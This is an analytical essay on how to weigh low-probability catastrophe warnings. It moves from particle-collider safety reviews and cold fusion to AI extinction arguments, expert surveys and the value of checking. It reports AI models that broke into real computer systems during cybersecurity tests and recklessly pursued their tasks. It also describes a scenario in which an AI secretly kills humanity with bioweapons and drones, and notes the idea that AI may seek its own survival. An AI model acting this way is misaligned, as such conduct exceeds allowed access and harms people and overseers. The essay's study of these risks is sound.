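Adrian Kent, who later proposed a survey of rival hypotheses as a safeguard against Pascal's mugging, thought the physicists had misunderstood their own figures. At the maximum risk that Dar and colleagues allowed, running RHIC for 500 million years would probably destroy the Earth. Over ten years, that risk is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

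The first version of the Brookhaven panel's review said that a bound of about one in 10,000, which would allow 600,000 expected deaths, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the panel removed such remarks, improved its bounds tenfold and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent's journal article then gave the panel's weakest remaining bound as 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 100,000 expected deaths. In 2015 he corrected these figures to 10⁻⁵ and 60,000 deaths, explaining that he had accidentally doubled the bound, but his 2026 essay uses the old figures again.

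Kent cites a British rule that a nuclear waste site should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. The same standard, applied to an accident that would kill everyone alive, would allow a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. One could reply that RHIC's benefits justified a higher risk, or that an asteroid is already more likely than this to cause extinction, so a smaller artificial risk hardly matters. Kent answers the second argument by saying that pointing out that far more people die of natural causes would not excuse a factory that killed 10,000 people a year.

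A more serious limitation is that the Moon's survival only sets an upper bound on the risk. It is compatible with a risk of 10⁻⁵, but equally compatible with no risk, as Kent himself stresses. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he also notes that the loopholes he found in the bounds don't affect the theoretical arguments, which Jaffe and colleagues had mainly relied on. Kent, a physicist outside the panel, therefore showed that the reassurance from cosmic rays was much weaker than the panel had told the public, but he didn't show that RHIC was dangerous.

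### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next warning concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate by Hawking radiation, an effect nobody had observed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

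Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) drew on this work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They began with cosmic rays, which often collide with the atmosphere at higher energies than the LHC can reach. More than 3 × 10²² such rays have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. The collisions on the Sun are equivalent to about a billion programmes.

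The objection about speed applies here too. A black hole from a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one from the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that most would have an electric charge, and that the Earth or the Sun would stop these. An uncharged black hole might escape from both, but not from a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano calculated that any black hole capable of destroying the Earth quickly would destroy white dwarfs even faster, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

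The LHC could destroy the Earth only if it made an uncharged black hole that didn't evaporate and the calculations about dense stars were also wrong. This argument for the LHC's safety is stronger than the one from 2003 because it holds even if Hawking radiation doesn't exist.

Johnson sees the succession of arguments as possible evidence that physicists had decided on the answer in advance. But an honest investigator would also replace a weak argument with a stronger one, so the changes alone don't show bias. Johnson also notes that the leading experts on such experiments are usually involved in them. He says that all five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division, but the review lists one, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. John Ellis, its first author, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", because the argument from cosmic rays always answered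 each new worry. The physicists may have been right about that. But if no result could have led CERN to stop, the review could not help it decide whether to switch the collider on, only help it explain the decision to others.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

All three investigations produced very reassuring answers, and physicists can make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this limits how much reassurance a calculation can provide. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that people need is:

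P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change this estimate. Even if the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the estimated risk would still be about one in a million.

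A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers. The argument about supernovae has around thirty steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a total chance of about 0.3 per cent.

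Weapons designers made a mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Another came to light at the LHC in 2007, when a magnet failed in a test because of a design error that, Johnson reports, four engineering reviews had missed.

RHIC's safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed five years after the collider started running. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and estimated that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, but their correction depends on further assumptions that could be wrong.

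Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final word.

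The weak point in their case is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which they admit is very hard to estimate. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If a reader thought the catastrophe had a one in a billion chance before seeing a safety report, then learned the report was worthless, they should usually return to about one in a billion, not jump to one in a thousand. The formula shows that one calculation can't justify extreme confidence, but other evidence might.

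### Whether any dismissal is safe

This reasoning might seem to make it unsafe to dismiss anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any attempted proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible way of causing a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two dangers cancel. As with Pascal's mugger, this works only if the probabilities are exactly equal.

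Their formula suggests a better reply. Suppose a seismologist gives the stranger's theory a credence of one in a million before checking it, then finds an error on the first page that would make the theory impossible. Suppose also that the seismologist has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong about the error. If the seismologist is wrong, the credence should return to roughly one in a million, so the overall credence is about one in a billion, and the chance of being wrong is no reason to keep reading.

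The answer changes if the claim was credible to begin with. If the seismologist had initially thought it 1 per cent likely to be true, the same check would have lowered that to about one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is 80,000 expected deaths, which could easily justify asking a colleague to look at the error too.

A second check helps most if it can fail only for different reasons than the first. In the safety report example, suppose a second argument has its own independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The 2008 LHC review is strong largely because it combines arguments in this way, although they share some physics and so aren't fully independent. Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing experts into a team that assesses the risk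 and a team that tries to prove the danger is real. This would have helped with a review that its first author considered a foregone conclusion.

They accept that their own argument may be wrong too. But even if there is a 90 per cent chance that people should accept the report's figure of one in a billion as it stands, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average probability is still about one in 10 million.

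### Reputation and cold fusion

Physicists could look into strangelets without being ridiculed, since the laboratories had asked them to. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation: Lessons from Cold Fusion*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that other claims may go unexamined because scientists fear what their colleagues will think. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a simple electrical cell at room temperature had produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and proposed nuclear fusion as the cause. Other laboratories mostly failed to repeat the experiment, and within months most physicists had rejected the claim.

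Price thinks cold fusion then fell into a "reputation trap". Anyone who took it seriously risked their standing, so few respected scientists looked at later evidence, and their absence made the subject seem even less credible. Cold fusion would be a benefit, not a catastrophe, but Price argues that wrongly dismissing a cheap, clean source of energy would also be a great loss. He expects warnings of novel technological disasters to face the same problem, because they too will be speculative, short of data and unconventional.

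*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes a related failure. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned for hours that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Even a one-in-ten chance that NASA's engineers were right would have made the risk about one in 1,000. Unlike advocates of cold fusion, the engineers who warned about the seals were recognised experts on them.

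The case against reopening cold fusion is strong. Nuclei repel one another, and nothing in a cell at room temperature should bring enough of them close enough to fuse. If ordinary fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, produced a watt of heat, it would release about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed nearby for an hour. Kent is more open to unconventional physics than most of his colleagues, but he sees no plausible reason to expect cold fusion to work. He adds that if it did work, it might make cheap and devastating radiation weapons possible.

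From 2015, Google funded a new investigation of cold fusion, spending about $10 million on a programme involving some thirty scientists. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. The programme shows that money and institutional support can get people out of a reputation trap. Its null result also makes another general search less worthwhile, unless someone has an experiment that earlier work didn't cover.

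Price could still be right about the reputation trap even if cold fusion is impossible. Dismissing ideas with a bad reputation is a quick and usually sensible way to avoid wasting time, but it becomes harmful when it stops people from responding to new evidence. The scientist might be embarrassed to be seen with the stranger's letter because of what colleagues would think, but that embarrassment isn't evidence about the Earth's core.

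### What past false alarms can show

Scientists might be less reluctant to investigate if false alarms were rarer than people think. Hansen and Tickner seem to suggest this is so, having confirmed only four of the 88 alleged false alarms they examined. But they left out warnings that regulators had never acted on, which include most baseless warnings because regulators seldom act without some evidence. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true, and acts on 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. Four out of five of its actions are justified, but only one in twenty of all the warnings is true, and that is the figure someone needs when deciding which warnings to investigate.

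Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was false, but nobody would be alive to record one that came true. The list of failures is therefore weaker evidence against the next prediction than a similar list of failed flood predictions would be. This doesn't help the stranger much, because scientists can test his theory without waiting for the end of the world. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a method for estimating catastrophic risks also gives the right frequency for smaller, more common disasters. If a resonance in the Earth's core could split the whole crust, it should probably have caused some smaller cracks already, and a seismologist could look for them.

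## Whether AI extinction arguments differ from ordinary fringe claims

A seismologist can test the stranger's theory by looking for the smaller cracks that a resonance in the Earth's core should already have caused. Nobody can observe a small extinction, but people can still examine an AI extinction argument one premise at a time. A typical version has three:

- Capability: within about twenty years, companies will build AI systems that are much better than people at nearly all mental work.
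- Conflict: at least one of these systems will pursue goals that are incompatible with human survival, and its developers will fail to correct it.
- Lethality: that system will manage to kill all or nearly all humans.

Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true, so a reader can estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities. A worried reader who assigns the premises 50, 40 and 25 per cent gets a risk of 5 per cent. A sceptical reader who assigns them 10, 10 and 1 per cent gets 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000.

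Most of the available evidence concerns only one premise, which limits how much it should change anyone's estimate. For instance, if the sceptical reader became certain of the capability premise, their estimate would rise only tenfold, to 0.1 per cent.

### What AI researchers estimate

Seismologists would give the stranger's theory almost no chance of being true, but many AI researchers think there is a substantial chance of an AI catastrophe. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

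Grace and colleagues' newest survey, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company affiliation. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that more than half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and that 72 per cent wanted researchers to give safety a higher priority. Most AI researchers therefore seem to consider extinction by AI improbable, but not a fringe claim.

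The question covers more than extinction, because people could permanently lose control of their future and still survive. Its wording may also affect the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

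Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. About 20,000 were invited in 2023, and 2,778 took part. If those who answered the extinction question were typical of all participants, about 1,400 published AI researchers would put the risk at 5 per cent or more, even if everyone who didn't respond would have answered zero. That is still far more expert support than the stranger has, since he can't name one seismologist who agrees with him.

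But self-selection can have a large effect. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Experts in building AI also may not have studied how it might kill people. In one survey of AI experts, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. In another, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risks as their greatest worry about AI. That is compatible with a 5 per cent estimate, since people can worry more about harms they think more likely.

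The surveys suggest that the argument has no obvious mistake. Thousands of researchers who could have spotted one have had years to do so, and many still take the conclusion seriously. But the surveys can't measure the risk, because the researchers have no records of past extinctions to base their answers on.

More recent surveys are less directly about extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models, though some may have been thinking of job losses or cyberattacks. According to MIT Sloan, a study of 272 experts put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk, but the catastrophes included people misusing AI to design biological weapons or hack computer systems.

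### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Individual researchers have given much higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio also became a campaigner. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving (2026) gives a figure of about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

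These figures estimate different things. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out that they rest on different assumptions. Irving gave no date in the interview Klainerman cites, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

Alexander describes critics who dismiss the warnings as self-serving. They say AI companies want to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. He replies that AI experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned. He adds that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed.

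Amodei's history is good evidence that he didn't invent his fears to sell a product. But it also means those fears didn't come from anything he has since seen inside an AI company, so his warning today adds less than one from someone persuaded by recent evidence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a more specific warning from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with a long record of concern about AI, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He too is talking about losing control, which might not end in extinction.

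People who lose money by giving a warning are easier to believe than people who profit from it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. Suppose 5 per cent of employees who believe in the danger would resign like this, but only 0.1 per cent of those who don't. A resignation would then have a likelihood ratio of 50 as evidence of sincerity. If 60 per cent of executives who believe in the danger would mention it to investors, and 30 per cent of those who don't would too, an executive's warning would have a ratio of only 2.

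Sincerity doesn't make anyone right, as with the stranger and his forty pages. Outsiders learn more about the danger from a resignation if the person worked with the models and can describe what alarmed them. The same discount for self-interest should apply to people who offer reassurance. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Someone who leaves a company to run a charity that warns about AI also gains a professional interest in the danger, though a much less lucrative one.

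The largest group warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), comes from 1,171 people who still work at leading AI companies. They say there is a real risk that AI will improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and they ask the American government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. A slowdown might reduce the value of their shares, but it might also protect the leading companies from new rivals, so it is hard to say whose interests the statement serves. It doesn't mention extinction, unlike the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), in which experts and public figures ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

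### Faster progress and real break-ins

In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published evidence about how fast they are improving. According to the philosopher Dan Williams's summary in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Williams adds that the length of the software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three or four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

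METR's finding supports the capability premise. If AI systems already speed up the work of improving AI, superhuman systems could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Companies are starting to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better one. But Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how that would turn out. METR measured how well models do tasks, and a model that improved twice as fast could still be perfectly obedient.

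The conflict premise needs evidence about how AI systems behave when nobody intends them to cause harm. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems during 2026. Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

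These break-ins show that a developer can lose track of what its models are doing and that the models may keep going when they have reason to stop, but not that the models wanted anything beyond finishing the task. A technology that people later make safe might also have early failures like these. Suppose such incidents were 90 per cent likely if developers are going to fail at controlling much stronger systems, and 45 per cent likely if they are going to succeed. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which should raise the sceptical reader's probability for the conflict premise from 10 to about 18 per cent.

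Even if this reader also became certain of the capability premise, their estimate of extinction would reach only about 0.2 per cent, because neither kind of evidence affects the 1 per cent they gave to lethality. A superhuman system with dangerous goals might cause terrible harm without killing nearly everyone. Someone who wanted to change this reader's mind, or to test the worried reader's 25 per cent, should therefore investigate what such a system could do, such as whether it could get a biological weapon made without human help, and how many people would survive that weapon.

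### The sceptics' case

The psychologist Steven Pinker opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with an account of human extinction that he finds absurd. It comes from "AI 2027", a scenario that Scott Alexander helped to write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. In an earlier letter, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls most such scenarios "preposterous".

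A story this detailed is almost certainly false, since every detail would have to be right. But the lethality premise requires only that some method of killing everyone would work. If there were a thousand mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of coming true, there would be a 10 per cent chance that one of them would. People who use this reply still need to give a reason to think that many methods would work, because a thousand impossible stories are no more worrying than one. Pinker also remarks that 2027 is only weeks away, but a 2027 without disaster would not count against the scenario, because the killing happens in 2030.

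Pinker also objects more generally to the idea of superintelligence, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that engineers can increase indefinitely. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He adds that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at forecasting and writing sonnets, often without special training. He also notes that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would improve much.

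Alexander makes the stronger argument about capability. AI systems have kept getting better at many things at once, and Pinker has underestimated them in past predictions. Pinker's point about experiments is more persuasive when applied to lethality. An AI that had read every paper on viruses might still need months of laboratory work to find out whether a new virus spread as planned, which would give people time to notice.

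Other sceptics object to the size of the claim. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to them, cites the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen similarly asked in 2023 what testable hypothesis people who fear AI had, and what would prove them wrong. The rule is reasonable for deciding what to believe. A reader with a credence of 0.01 per cent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to think extinction as likely as not. But a ratio of about 100 would raise the same credence to 1 per cent, which could justify a great deal of checking. Finding extraordinary evidence for or against a claim also requires investigating it.

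Williams thinks the sceptics' reasons show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about how fast and how far AI will change the world, and that none is decisive. He also notes that low probability estimates can be badly wrong. In 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. That is a reason to distrust confident doubts about AI's capabilities, but it doesn't support confident predictions of extinction, which have no comparable record of success.

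The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar things have happened, on a well-tested theory or on personal judgment. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgment. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". Shendruk similarly complains that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific although no data support it.

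This is a strong objection to treating 10 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker one to investigating, because people usually investigate when they lack reliable figures. A council that has no idea how likely its dam is to fail has more reason to call an engineer than one with good statistics. Rejecting the high estimates also doesn't support a low one, because if judgment can't justify 10 per cent, it can't justify one in a million either.

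According to *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), Pinker thinks the arguments of people who fear extinction deserve much more scrutiny. He and Alexander disagree about what that scrutiny would find.

### Who owes evidence for a prior

In January 2026 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell published a short version of the stakes argument that relies on a credence of 1 per cent. He argues that superintelligence is possible in principle, so people will probably build it eventually. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, he says, and reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of it within five years. He thinks urgent investigation and spending on precautions are warranted if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people will build a technology they can't be confident of surviving.

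His 1 per cent is the chance of building the technology, not the chance of extinction. If superintelligence had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, which is still far above the probabilities that make Pascal's mugging a problem.

One critic answered that any particular decade, out of all the possible ones, has well under a 1 per cent chance of producing superintelligence. The critic recalled that Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's computing machine in 1843, a century before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that a decade is a much better candidate if AI has just made surprising progress and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could follow. He thinks the present would surely rank among the hundred greatest periods of progress in computing before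 superintelligence. If superintelligence were equally likely to follow any of them, the chance that it would follow this one would be 1 per cent.

The same critic thought current methods were irrelevant to superintelligence. That view is much harder to maintain if, as Williams describes, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

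David Thorstad, who denies in his work on norms of inquiry that anyone has an epistemic duty to investigate, raises a more basic objection to arguments like this. It comes from an earlier dispute with Chappell about the distant future. Preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if humanity would then be safe for a very long time, because if the risk stayed high, a later catastrophe would probably kill everyone anyway. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In 2022 Thorstad called the case for it inconclusive.

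Chappell replied that an inconclusive case can be enough, because one credible model with high stakes makes the expected value high even if that model is probably wrong. Suppose a project is worth 1 unit on a model of the future that is 99 per cent likely to be right, and 1,000,000 units on a model that is 1 per cent likely to be right. Its expected value is about 10,000 units, almost all of it from the unlikely model. Someone who used only the likelier model would underestimate the project's value by a factor of about 10,000.

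In December 2025 Thorstad named this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that it gives a claim a substantial probability without substantial new evidence. He thinks a strong, initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before anyone gives it a probability like 1 per cent, and that people shouldn't replace that argument with "manufactured probabilities". As an example, he describes a "time of carols", a future in which people spend their lives tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. If being possible were enough to give this future a 1 per cent probability, it could make preventing extinction look terrible.

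Another critic of Chappell gives an example from physics. The force of gravity falls with the square of the distance, so the exponent is −2. Suppose someone who doesn't know this considers −2, −20 and −200, and cautiously gives each of the two wrong answers a probability of about 3.3 per cent. The average exponent is then about −9.2. Even small probabilities can determine the result when the quantities attached to them are large.

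Chappell answers that Thorstad misread him. He was explaining how expected value works, and his 1 per cent was an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis credible. He thinks the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. A defender of this view adds that people want to survive and will work to make themselves safer, whereas hardly anyone wants a future of compulsory carols. Chappell also denies that his opponents' low priors are correct by default. He says people who disagree about what is implausible should look for common ground and argue from there. He thinks that refusing to give a probability amounts in practice to giving zero.

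Chappell and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. To change Thorstad's mind, Chappell has to offer him new evidence, not just repeat "1 per cent". But a person deciding what to investigate also needs a reason for a very low credence. Under Kaas's magical coin test, a sceptic who would move to 1 per cent after far fewer than 13 heads in a row can't really have begun at one in a million.

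Thorstad's objection is strongest against the time of perils, because nobody has evidence about how safe people will be in a thousand years. It is weakest against the capability premise, for which there are now years of measurements. The break-ins offer some support for the conflict premise, so a substantial credence in it isn't manufactured either. The gambit is most tempting for lethality, since the worried reader's 25 per cent and the sceptical reader's 1 per cent are both mostly guesses, and neither reader can fairly place the whole burden of proof on the other.

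### Three meanings of "Pascalian"

People who call AI extinction arguments Pascalian may mean that the chance of catastrophe is tiny. The chance that the mugger has magic powers is tiny, but the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, on most researchers' estimates or even on the sceptical reader's estimate of one in 10,000. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* raises the objection about rival gods against the original wager. That objection is weaker against AI extinction arguments because the evidence about AI isn't balanced. The break-ins are some evidence that advanced AI will be hard to control, and there is no matching evidence that checking it too carefully would lead it to destroy humanity.

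They may instead mean that one person's effort is very unlikely to make a difference, which is often true. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. If a thousand of them shared the credit equally, each would have reduced the risk by one in a million and saved about 8,000 lives. As with voting in a close election, a contribution this small can still be worthwhile. But the danger itself is not necessarily remote just because each person's share in preventing it is small.

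The third complaint is that the numbers have no evidence behind them, which can be fair even when the numbers are large. A made-up credence of 20 per cent is no better founded than Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. The 0.1 per cent in the calculation about mathematicians has this problem, since nobody knows how much their work would reduce the risk. Someone who makes this complaint should ask where a figure came from and what would change it, instead of treating it as tiny. A scientist deciding whether to open the colleague's reading list could first ask the colleague the same questions.

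### What it is worth paying to check

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 how much people should spend to reduce the risk from AI. Preventing one death is worth roughly $10 million, according to estimates based on how much Americans pay to avoid small dangers. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones also compared AI with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of the US population. The country gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response. Neither comparison includes future generations.

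Applying the formula for the old dam to these figures gives the value of checking. Suppose the loss, L, is $10 million for each American. A safety programme would cost $1,000 per person, a little over 1 per cent of a year's output, and remove a tenth of the risk. A long pause in developing advanced AI would cost $50,000 per person in lost benefits and remove half of it. These costs and effects are illustrative. The action threshold is 0.1 per cent for the programme and 1 per cent for the pause. For each precaution, the table gives the value of a perfect check if no other precaution is available. A perfect check would reveal whether AI will cause extinction if nobody takes the precaution.

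| Credence in extinction | Value per person before a safety programme | Value per person before a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 | $50 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $495 |
| 0.1% | $999 | $4,950 |
| 1% | $990 | $49,500 |
| 10% | $900 | $45,000 |

A perfect check before deciding on a pause would be worth about $17 billion to the country even at a credence of 0.001 per cent. A check before deciding on the safety programme is never worth more than the programme's cost of $1,000 per person. But a pause is so expensive that a check would be worth almost as much to someone with a credence of 10 per cent, who would pause at once if checking were impossible, as to someone with a credence of 1 per cent.

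No check is perfect, so these are upper limits. If the choice is whether to pause, a research project as fallible as the council's quick survey has value only for people who put the probability that the danger is real between about 0.13 and 4.3 per cent. Whatever the project reported, someone who starts at 0.01 per cent wouldn't support a pause, and someone who starts at 10 per cent still would. Changing the first person's decision would take evidence about a hundred times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Changing the second person's would take evidence about eleven times more likely if the danger isn't real than if it is. A project that could produce either kind of evidence would be worth much more to both of them than another survey of opinion.

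Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in November, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Suppose Hodak is right, and the loss of privacy and freedom raises the cost of a pause to $200,000 per person. The threshold for supporting a pause then rises to 4 per cent. A believer with a credence of 10 per cent should still support the pause if there is no time to check, but would now gain $180,000 from a perfect check, four times as much as before. Supporters of a pause therefore have more to gain from finding out whether it is necessary when its side effects are worse.

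Sceptics have a similar reason to want a check if they expect to lose the political argument, because calling the danger absurd won't prevent a pause unless it changes the government's mind. Someone with a credence of 0.1 per cent would value a perfect check at $4,950 if the government won't pause without one. The same check is worth $49,950 to that person if the government is about to impose the $50,000 pause and would cancel it on learning that the danger isn't real.

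Both sides would need to agree in advance on what evidence would settle the decision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and which methods could address each one, as a step towards agreement on when it would be safe to continue development. It predicts many contradictory answers at first, with no clear majority. But a government that paused without this agreement wouldn't know when to end the pause, and the losses from pausing would grow every year.

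## What people learn when they examine AI extinction arguments

Most people deciding whether to support a pause would read and discuss some arguments about AI extinction rather than fund research. Reading and discussion are useful checks only if they can change people's minds and move them towards the truth more often than away from it.

### A mathematician starts reading

Timothy Gowers began to study the subject in 2026 because of the stakes. He explains that Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research for AI safety right after winning a Fields Medal, asked him to join a new institute's advisory panel. Gowers was not an expert and was less concerned than Tsimerman, but he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

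Part of him had been resisting the subject. He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce the risk. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Licon's meat-eater threw away pamphlets for the same reason.

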